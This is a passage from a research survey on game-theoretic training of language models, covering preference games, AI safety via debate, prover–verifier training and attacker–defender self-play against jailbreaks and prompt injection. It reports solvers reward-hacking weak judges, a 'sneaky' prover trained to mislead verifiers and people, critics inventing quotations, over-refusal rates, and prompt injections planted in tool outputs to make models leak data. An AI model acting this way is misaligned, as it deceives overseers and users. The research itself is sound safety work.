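Developers usually train language models on human preferences instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns to give each answer a single score so that the scores predict which answer people prefer, much as Elo ratings predict who wins a match. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

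Like an Elo rating, a single score per answer can't describe a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of people rank the answers A, B and C as follows:

- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Majority preferences can form a strategic cycle even when each person's own ranking is consistent. For example, two thirds of people may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

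Suppose the groups make up 34, 33 and 33 percent of the population. Then 67 percent of people prefer A to B, 67 percent prefer B to C, and 66 percent prefer C to A. If the reward model's training data contains every pair equally often, A gets the highest score because it wins slightly more comparisons. A language model that only maximises this score will always answer A, although 66 percent of people prefer C to A. If one percent of the population moves from group 1 to group 2, B gets the highest score and the language model will always answer B.

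*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue for treating preferences as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its answer. The payoffs add up to 1, so one policy's gain is the other's loss, and the value of the game is ½. On average, people prefer an equilibrium policy's answers at least half the time, whatever policy produced the alternative.

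In the example, the equilibrium policy answers A, B and C with probabilities of 34, 32 and 34 percent. After one percent of people change groups, these become 34, 34 and 32 percent, so a small change in the population now causes a small change in the policy. But whichever answer a user receives, about two thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative.

### What the preference theorems guarantee

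*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the symmetry of this game to find an equilibrium with a single learner. Its method, self-play preference optimization, samples several outputs from the current policy and has a judge compare them. Each output's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. If the learner uses a no-regret algorithm, the average of its policies provably approaches an equilibrium, with an error of at most twice the learner's regret per round. This matches the earlier formula, which adds the two players' regrets.

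The theorem does not cover the last policy, and one of their experiments shows why that matters. A simulated four-legged robot walked across a plane, and the judge preferred one finishing point to another if it lay up to an eighth of a turn further around the centre. During training, the robot's finishing point kept circling the centre. On average this matched the equilibrium, which spreads the finishing points evenly in all directions. A version saved from this run would presumably lose to another that finished slightly further round.

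Swamy and colleagues note that an optimistic learning rule would give a guarantee for the last policy. The practical version of their method returns the single policy that does best on validation data, so the theorem about averages does not apply to it. They tested this version on simulated control tasks and simple choices, not on language models.

Munos and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the last policy because storing and running many old language models is expensive. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first mixes the current policy π with a fixed reference policy ρ, and then improves on the mixture:

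π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηλ) × ρ(y)^(ηλ)

π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y) × e^(η × P(y beats π_mix))

Here *y* is an answer, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull, as in the section on Stratego. Nash-MD closely resembles magnetic mirror descent, but it also uses the mixture as the learner's opponent. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the KL divergence between the regularized equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). With λ = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates, and halving λ quadruples that number.

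This proof assumes a table with a probability for every answer, and the policy converges to a compromise with the reference, not to the equilibrium of the original preferences. Munos and colleagues also tested a neural version on summarising text, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the final judge. They trained one model against an opponent that included a small share of the reference. The judge preferred this model to one trained by plain self-play in 59 percent of comparisons. A model trained only to beat the reference did so 94 percent of the time, but lost to the mixture-trained model 84 percent of the time. All these models came from the same experiment, so the results do not show how well a newly trained opponent would do against them.

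*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights can reach the original equilibrium. After an initial phase, the current policy's exploitability shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer a positive probability. A single nonsense answer that loses to all the others breaks this condition, so the theorem has little bearing on a language model choosing among all possible texts. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes the theory of learning such games from fresh comparisons as limited.

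All these guarantees also depend on the judge. During training, a preference model or another language model usually judges in place of people, and the learner can at best reach an equilibrium of that model's preferences. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a preference game on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A frozen, weaker model compared two solutions by the model in training, giving a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The model in training learned to exploit the judge's errors faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, although the researchers had thought that seeing a correct solution might make the judge harder to fool. The experiment was preliminary, but it shows that comparing answers does not by itself correct a judge that favours the wrong things.

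### Debate and the argument for honesty

Debate is meant to help the judge by having one model point out the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* uses Go as an example. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can have a second copy play against the first until the game ends, and then count the score. In the proposed game, two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

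The proposal is based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of its examples, Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. Alice must also say how many are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it in two, and Bob again picks a half with a false count. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Since a capable opponent can expose any lie this way, Alice's best policy is to give the right total at the start.

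*AI safety via debate* generalises this with a theorem. If both sides play perfectly, a judge with only a reasonable amount of computation can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. One example is finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The argument assumes that the judge gets the last, smallest step right, but people may reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion or can't follow the reasoning. The argument also assumes that Bob can find the lie. In the example, he has to count the primes himself to know which half is wrong. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework can require the honest side to simulate exponentially many steps of computation. They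 design protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

*AI safety via debate* includes a small test with images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a judge, which was a fixed image classifier. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels, 88.9 percent after a debate in which the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit, and 74.4 percent when the dishonest player did not have to commit. The players used tree search and did no learning, so the test does not show whether training would lead to honest play. But it shows how a strong player exploits a judge, because successful liars mostly argued that the digit was an 8 or a 9, while the judge's errors with random pixels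 were scattered among the digits.

Even with a good judge, training may not reach the honest equilibrium. *AI safety via debate* describes a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. It suggests training against a pool of old opponents but notes that this might not work. Debaters could also settle into stable, honest play but have blind spots, as KataGo did, that leave them unable to refute an unfamiliar kind of lie.

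Training can also stop close to the equilibrium without reaching it. The theorem concerns perfect play, and nobody has shown that nearly perfect debaters are nearly honest. The 2018 proposal expresses only the hope that such debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead.

### Prover–verifier training

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained the judge as well. They trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to score how likely each solution is to be right. A prompt tells the prover to be helpful or sneaky. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The game is not zero-sum, because the helpful prover and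 the verifier both benefit when the verifier gives a correct solution a high score.

In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. Both models start every round from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data change between rounds. The verifier trains on solutions from all past provers, much as a player in fictitious play responds to all of an opponent's past strategies.

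An answer key plays the role that the rules play in Go. If the sneaky prover fools the verifier, the solution is still labelled wrong in the answer key, and the next verifier can learn from it. This corrects some of the verifier's errors, but it works only for problems whose answers are already known.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions as the rounds went on. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers, using three different reward rules, which is close to the fresh-opponent test. When the verifier had about a hundredth of the prover's computation, none of these attacks on verifiers from after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding for most of the five rounds. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak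 provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either, possibly because a prover can predict a similar model's mistakes more easily.

The training also affected how well people could check the solutions. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for the contractors to judge. After prover–verifier training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct, though fewer than after training for correctness alone. In a pilot study with design flaws, the contractors got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also made that prover better at misleading people.

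The reward rule also mattered. Under one alternative, the time the sneaky prover needed did not rise steadily from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

### Debaters trained by self-play

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters without an answer key. One Gemini model played both a solver, which wrote a solution to a hard mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, frozen throughout, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

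For comparison, they trained a solver against the same judge without a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is called reward hacking. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 30 percent of the way through training about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic gave no improvement, so training the two together seems to have mattered.

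Kenton and colleagues checked for cycling by playing solvers and critics from different points in training against each other. Both sides improved early on, then stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through training, and no clear cycle appeared. They compared each version only with opponents from slightly earlier or later, so they could have missed a slow cycle. These matches also don't show whether a newly trained critic could beat the final solver.

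The judge's errors caused more trouble than cycling. When the critic had no word limit, its criticisms grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

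A judge that makes mistakes can still favor correct solutions, as long as it accepts valid criticism more often than false criticism. Suppose it accepts valid criticism of a wrong solution with probability *c*, and false criticism of a correct solution with probability *f*. The solver wins with probability 1 − *f* when its solution is correct and 1 − *c* when it is wrong, so being correct improves its chances by *c* − *f*. If *c* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.3, the judge makes many mistakes, but the solver still wins 70 percent of the time with correct solutions and 20 percent with wrong ones. If long, emphatic criticism raises both probabilities to 0.95, the solver wins 5 percent of the time either way and has no incentive to be correct.

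Training rewards the critic for raising both probabilities, and raising *f* may be easier. Kenton and colleagues told one critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but it became just as adversarial as one told to attack, because its reward was the same. In another experiment, they rewarded a critic only for bringing the judge to the right verdict. It improved slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained to do so directly. This counts against the assumption that a debater who sees an error can easily get the judge to see it.

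When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply kept the judge's verdicts more accurate and brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found no benefit from replies on programming and logic tasks, but that result concerns debate at test time. In those tests, debate helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone.

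The favourable result from Google DeepMind may also depend on the task and the models. Kenton and colleagues contrast it with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. All these experiments used AI judges, while the original proposal relied on human ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and weaker AI judges, so results with a weak AI judge may underestimate how much debate can help a person.

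## Small language models trained as attacker and defender

Judging whether a model has given a dangerous answer is often easier than judging which side of a debate is right about a hard mathematics problem, so several groups have built contests around the first kind of judgment. An attacker writes a prompt meant to make the defender fail, the defender answers, and a third model judges the answer. Three such methods, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO, have trained the same defender, an open model with 7 billion parameters called Qwen2.5-7B. Their developers disagree about whether the two roles should share a network, whether the game should be zero-sum, and which learning rule is stable.

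### One network in both roles

Self-RedTeam, published in June 2025, is the method for which Liu and colleagues proved their safety theorem about attackers and defenders at equilibrium. One network plays both roles, rewriting a seed request into a more deceptive prompt as the attacker and then answering it as the defender. In each role, it reasons privately before writing, and the other role sees only the final text.

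Half of the seeds are harmful requests and half are harmless. The attacker must make the harmful requests look innocent and the harmless ones look suspicious while keeping each request's intent. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could earn the highest reward by refusing every request, which would make it perfectly safe but useless.

A classifier decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender earns *h* for a harmless answer and −*h* for a harmful one. It also earns *f* for refusing a harmful prompt or engaging with a harmless one, and −*f* for doing the opposite. The table shows the defender's total, and the attacker gets its negative.

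| | Defender refuses | Defender answers harmlessly | Defender gives a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | *h* + *f* | *h* − *f* | −*h* − *f* |
| Harmless prompt | *h* − *f* | *h* + *f* | −*h* + *f* |

Both roles also earn a reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping the seed's intent, so the full game is only approximately zero-sum. The two roles share weights, so every update has to serve opposite goals. Liu and colleagues rescaled the rewards separately for each role and found this critical for learning both.

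Their theorem assumes a simpler reward, which is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, with refusals counting as safe. Suppose a defender at equilibrium gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, so the defender's payoff could be no higher than −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it was not playing a best response, as equilibrium requires. The proof therefore relies on the option of refusing everything, a useless policy that the harmless seeds are meant to discourage.

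With the rewards in the table, this argument still holds for every prompt that the classifier labels harmful. For prompts it labels harmless, the argument holds only if *h* is larger than *f*, because otherwise refusing earns no more than a harmful answer does. This condition could matter because the classifier might label a well-disguised attack harmless.

Early in training, the defender did badly, but it then improved steadily while the attacker's success fell. The attacker's tactics also show the mode collapse described earlier. Against a frozen defender, the attacker used a single tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, and the attacks often departed from the seed's intent. When both roles learned, no tactic made up more than 30 percent of the attacks.

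The harmless seeds did not always prevent excessive refusals. Without private reasoning, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained by self-play complied with only 52.8 percent of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, compared with 85.2 percent with private reasoning.

### Gibberish and the zero-sum reward

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against both the shared network and the zero-sum reward. They say that sharing weights mixes opposite goals, and that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to use as a defender. Liu and colleagues' tests don't settle the second point, because they measure how the model responds to harmful requests, not whether a user could switch it into the attacker's role. Paulus and colleagues instead train two separate models with their method, AdvGame, which they first released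 in December 2025.

In AdvGame, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by steering the user toward safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither compliance nor deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and gives the defender little useful practice.

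They therefore swap the two goals. When the seed is harmful, the defender's reward is for deflecting and the attacker's is for getting it to comply. When the seed is harmless, the defender's reward is for complying and the attacker's is for getting it to deflect. Suppose a judge scores answers to a harmful request from 0 to 10 on each quality:

| Defender's answer | Deflection | Compliance | Zero-sum attacker earns | AdvGame attacker earns |
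|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe redirection | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The zero-sum attacker gains as much from a gibberish answer as from a harmful one, whereas the AdvGame attacker gains only from a harmful one. The AdvGame judge compares two texts instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at comparisons. An attack that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that preserves it.

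The argument depends on how the judge treats gibberish, so it doesn't apply to every zero-sum game. Self-RedTeam's classifier would presumably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, which puts it in the middle column of the earlier table. Gibberish is then worth less to the attacker than a harmful answer when the prompt is harmful, and is the attacker's worst result when the prompt is harmless. AdvGame's published ablations don't include a zero-sum version, so how much the swap helps is unknown.

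Giving up the zero-sum reward also removes the guarantee that average policies approach equilibrium, as Shapley's example showed. Paulus and colleagues instead prove that their game has a unique equilibrium when each policy is a table of probabilities and both players are penalized for moving away from a reference policy.

The proof suggests that this game is less prone to cycling than rock-paper-scissors. The defender sees each prompt before answering, so its best answer does not depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. Once the defender has learned the best answer to every prompt, the attacker only has to find the prompts that work best against those answers.

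However, the proof assumes that the defender at equilibrium knows the original seed, which the trained defender never sees. If the same words could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the right answer would depend on how often the attacker used them for each, much as the right response to a possible bluff in Stratego depends on how often the opponent bluffs. The attacker and defender could then cycle, each adapting to the other's latest change. The rule that attacks must keep the seed's intent should make this rare. A more likely cause of cycling is that a network forgets how to handle one attack while learning to handle another.

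### What the moving average contributes

AdvGame's main version learns by direct preference optimization (DPO). Given two texts, DPO makes the one the judge preferred more likely and the other less likely, relative to the reference policy. The newest networks do not write these texts themselves. Paulus and colleagues keep a moving average of each network's weights, and the averaged networks write the attacks and the answers:

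new average = (1 − γ) × old average + γ × newest weights

The averaged networks are also the final attacker and defender. Munos and colleagues had used a similar average in Nash-MD as a practical substitute for mixing a policy with its reference policy.

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate. In the formula as written, this gives the newest network 95 percent of the weight, so the average lags by about a twentieth of an update. By the usual convention, a decay rate of 0.95 would put that weight on the old average, for a lag of 19 updates. The longer lag seems more likely because removing the average had a large effect.

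They changed one part of the method at a time to test its effect. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, against Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of prewritten attacks.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
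| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Removing the moving average hurt results the most. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model learning from its own newest output overfits to its recent changes. But removing the average probably also changes which network is kept at the end, because a run without it has no averaged network to keep.

Fixing the attacker worsened the results much less. The fixed attacker learned to write in the required format but did not learn to make its attacks succeed. Attack success on WildJailbreak still fell by 53 percentage points from the original model, compared with 61 when the attacker also learned to succeed, so most of the measured gain did not depend on the attacker improving.

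Liu and colleagues found similar results with Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 56.6 percent of the time against a defender trained on fixed prompts and 48.9 percent against one trained by self-play. On HarmBench there was almost no difference. But testing with attacks written in advance may understate the benefit of training against a learning opponent, because that benefit should be greatest against attackers that adapt.

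### A disagreement about stability

Paulus and colleagues also tried group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of policy gradient common in training language models. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

In AdvGame, GRPO, which makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely, made rewards fluctuate sharply and left the defender with lower rewards than DPO did. Attack success ended at 14.9 percent on HarmBench and 22.3 percent on WildJailbreak.

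Adding the moving average to GRPO raised these figures to 33.6 and 55.6 percent. GRPO is designed to learn from the current model's output, but here the averaged model generated the texts. So moving averages do not always stabilize safety training. When the newest models generated the texts, GRPO did better than DPO, although the GRPO and DPO versions also used different kinds of judge.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) then reported stable training with GRPO, using a method they call AdvGRPO. It trains separate attacker and defender models in turn, each for ten steps while the other stays frozen. The attacker also trains alone before the two train against each other. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones.

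When the defender dominates, GRPO gives the attacker little training signal. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the attacker writes groups of eight attacks, each with a 1 percent chance of success. In 92 percent of groups, all eight attacks fail, so their rewards are identical and every advantage is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce this problem by using graded rewards, but the signal is still weak when the attacker almost always fails.

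Their judge scores how well the answer addresses the harmful request (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*), each from 0 to 10. The attack score is

A = a(c + d) / 200

For harmful requests, the attacker earns A and the defender earns 1 − A. These always add up to 1, so this part of the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, although the attacker also earns a reward for the quality of its prompt. Gibberish has an *a* of zero, so the attacker gains nothing from it. A suitable judge can therefore remove the problem that Paulus and colleagues identified while keeping the rewards opposed.

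With this reward, however, the defender might gain from giving unreadable answers to harmful requests. To prevent one kind of unreadable answer, Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward when more than 30 percent of the letters in its answer to an English request come from non-Latin scripts. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and it earns a reward for answering those helpfully, which discourages it from refusing everything.

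In the main run, the attacker started with high rewards, then the defender began to catch up. Both sides' rewards fluctuated as they adapted, then levelled off after about 500 steps. The defender remained helpful on harmless requests throughout.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use "stability" in their ablations to mean this helpfulness, whereas Paulus and colleagues were describing erratic rewards, so the two reports conflict less than they seem to. AdvGame's GRPO version did have trouble with helpfulness on Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 1.5 percent, but the defender complied with only 45.6 percent of that collection's harmless prompts, compared with 69.9 percent for the DPO version and 98.8 percent for the original model. Paulus and colleagues attribute the low compliance to a weak attacker that wrote too few convincing harmless prompts. They also compare AdvGame with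 Lifelong Safety Alignment, which alternates between attacker and defender. The latter's defender almost never gave a harmful answer but complied with only 11.2 percent of the harmless prompts.

It is still unclear why GRPO worked better at Microsoft. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the attacker's early training, the ten-step turns and the separate scaling of each reward, one at a time. The defender stayed helpful in every case, so none of the three is necessary for stability as they define it. The early training and separate scaling did seem to make the defender safer. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8 percent with the full method, 32.1 percent without the early training and 30.4 percent without separate scaling. But each figure is an average of only three runs, and without the early training the standard deviation between runs was 16.9 points.

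Paulus and colleagues had acknowledged that better settings or rewards might fix GRPO, and the later results suggest they were right. The remaining differences include the judge and the number of trainable weights, since AdvGRPO trains only small add-on modules called adapters.

The next table gives each group's own results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training, in percent. The first two result columns show attack success, and the last shows compliance with harmless prompts from WildJailbreak.

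| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 100 → 94.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

The groups' figures for the untrained model differ because they scored answers differently, so small differences between methods mean little. AdvGame still had the largest relative reduction in attack success on WildJailbreak, at 88 percent, compared with 75 percent for AdvGRPO with the larger attacker. In percentage points, AdvGRPO's reduction was slightly larger because its starting figure was higher. Training against the larger attacker made AdvGRPO's defender safer but less willing to answer harmless prompts.

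### Do attacks narrow when both sides learn?

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers trained with GRPO settled on a few patterns, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that attacks stay varied in self-play. They suspect that this narrowing explains why their defender remained weak against DAN. They chose their final defender from the point in training when the attack score levelled off, because further training risked overfitting it to those few patterns.

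They also tried an entropy bonus to keep the attacks varied. It made attacks on the same request differ slightly more but lowered the success rate from 83.9 to 73.4 percent, and the attacker mostly reworded the same few approaches. However, the comparison used a frozen defender, and Liu and colleagues also saw attacks narrow when the defender was frozen.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, directly compared frozen and learning defenders. Tava measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between attacks on the same request, divided by that average before training. A value of 0.5 means the attacks differ half as much, on average, as they did before training.

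| Attacker updates | Frozen defender | Learning defender | Learning defender, attacker at half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |

Training the defender as well delayed the narrowing of attacks but did not prevent it. Diversity rose to 1.138 before it fell. Self-RedTeam's runs may have ended before their attacks narrowed, or its different learning rule may have helped keep them diverse. Tava ran each version only once, and because the defender's updates were short, more defender training might have changed the outcome.

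The attacker's range of attacks probably narrowed because its reward depended only on success. From the first update onward, its successful attacks were more alike than its attacks overall. The same was true at all 72 updates in three earlier runs from *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). An attack that resembled a recent success was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, and updating the defender barely changed this advantage. Each update therefore pushed the attacker toward a narrower group of attacks.

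### Looking for a cycle

None of the three groups played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, so their results can't rule out cycling. Self-RedTeam's defender improved steadily against the current attacker, AdvGame's rewards were smooth with DPO, and AdvGRPO's rewards levelled off. A pair of models that kept returning to old strategies could produce any of these curves. The fluctuations under GRPO are only weak evidence of cycling, because noisy updates would look the same.

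Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, did run this test, on a method designed to prevent both narrowing and forgetting. DACE sorts attacks into 120 types, formed from 12 categories of harm and 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for types it has rarely used. The defender also practises against an archive of earlier successful attacks. If an archived attack has succeeded *s* times and failed *f* times, its estimated chance of success is

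(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A newly stored attack has succeeded once, so its estimated success rate starts at 2/3. Both counts shrink by 10 percent each round, so older results matter less as the defender changes. The method usually replays attacks with high estimates but sometimes picks ones whose estimates are uncertain. This resembles AlphaStar's prioritized choice of opponents, except that the archive stores fixed prompts instead of players that can respond.

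Yu and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different rounds on HarmBench. Later attackers did better against any given defender, and later defenders did better against any given attacker. No attacker succeeded in more than 1.88 percent of attempts against a defender from a later round. This is good evidence that DACE did not cycle. But the differences are small. When attackers and defenders came from the same round, success rates ranged from 1.56 to 3.44 percent, which is only 5 to 11 successes if the test had 320 prompts, as seems likely from those percentages. The archive may also have prevented cycling that would otherwise occur.

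*CHASE* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on training curves, because the attacker's success rate rose while the defender was getting safer. Over three rounds of training both models, that rate rose from 51 to 62 to 76 percent. But the harmful answers the attacker obtained became much less convincing, and a score that takes their quality into account fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender also improved against five other attacks in every round, though by less each time.

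*Peer Pressure* (2026) trains groups of attackers to hide weaknesses in computer code and groups of defenders to find them. It then measures their progress by testing them against past opponents and an outside attacker rather than by the training reward, because these opponents do not change when one side stops improving.

### Testing the finished defender

As far as their published tests show, none of the three groups trained a new attacker against the finished defender, as researchers did with KataGo. Liu and colleagues used existing automated methods that adapt their attacks to the target model. One of these, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-7B 80 percent of the time, down from 88. Paulus and colleagues used three other adaptive methods, which succeeded 7 to 25 percent of the time, and the attacker trained alongside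 the defender, which succeeded 11 percent of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their defenders only on attacks written in advance.

Adaptive methods are a harder test than a fixed collection of prompts, but they search for a successful prompt separately for each request. A newly trained attacker could learn to exploit a weakness across many requests, as the Go adversary learned to trap rings of stones.

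Yu and colleagues came closest to such a test when they tried attackers on defenders the attackers had not trained against. They compared DACE with *MAGIC* (2026), an earlier method with a separate attacker and defender. The table shows success rates, in percent, on 600 harmful requests.

| Attacker | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender | Average against four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.5 | 10.3 | 33.5 |
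| MAGIC's, after training | 3.8 | 3.7 | 14.3 |
| DACE's, after training | 16.3 | 5.3 | 67.7 |

MAGIC's attacker ended up weaker than an untrained model, so the low failure rate of MAGIC's defender against it is little evidence of safety. DACE's attacker succeeded against the same defender four times as often as MAGIC's attacker did, even though it hadn't trained against that defender.

DACE's attacker had a low success rate against its own defender, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of strong defence. But the untrained model succeeded about twice as often when it attacked that defender, even though DACE's attacker was twice as successful as the untrained model against the other models. This is what we would expect if the defender had learned to recognise its training partner's attacks better than attacks in general. DACE's defender also failed in 79.1 percent of cases against attacks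 spread over several turns, which it had not met in training. The original model failed in 94.9 percent.

Liu and colleagues' experiments took two to four hours each on four graphics processors, so training a new attacker would have taken little compute, about as much as one more ablation.

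## GPT-Red: attacker–defender self-play at the scale of a production model

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an internal model that attacks other language models, on a far larger budget than any of the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. Its attacks are mainly prompt injections, which are instructions planted to make a model disobey its developer or user. In a direct injection, a user writes a message meant to override the developer's rules. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in something the model reads during a task, such as an email, a web page or a file.

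Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much compute for GPT-Red as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production GPT-5-series model. The attacker and the defenders are separate models, as in AdvGame. OpenAI does not release the attacker.

### One round of training

Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as a coding job with its files, and a defender model to carry it out.
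2. It picks the place where the attack will go, usually the output of a tool the defender uses, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, reads the responses and revises. It then submits one final attack, and the program discards the practice attempts.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
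5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Graders check whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed its task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker can change only one tool output or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message, and after a practice attempt it sometimes sees everything the defender wrote and the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words. When Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender, it succeeded on more tasks by revising one attack than by making independent attempts.

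The game is also less like rock-paper-scissors because GPT-Red can test its attacks on the defender instead of predicting from past rounds what will work, and the defender, as in AdvGame, reads the attack before it responds. If training did cycle, the more likely cause would again be a network forgetting what it learned earlier.

### Rewards and validity

The two sides' rewards are often not exact opposites. In an indirect injection, the attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal within the rules, while the defender must ignore the planted instructions and finish the original task. If the defender resists the attack but gets the task wrong, both sides fail. The defender therefore has a reason not to ignore everything it reads. Because the game is then not zero-sum, the guarantee about average policies does not apply, as with AdvGame.

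Other tasks have rewards that are closer to zero-sum. For direct injections, a program usually checks whether the defender broke a rule, and the rewards are often symmetric. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help from a model, a grader measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

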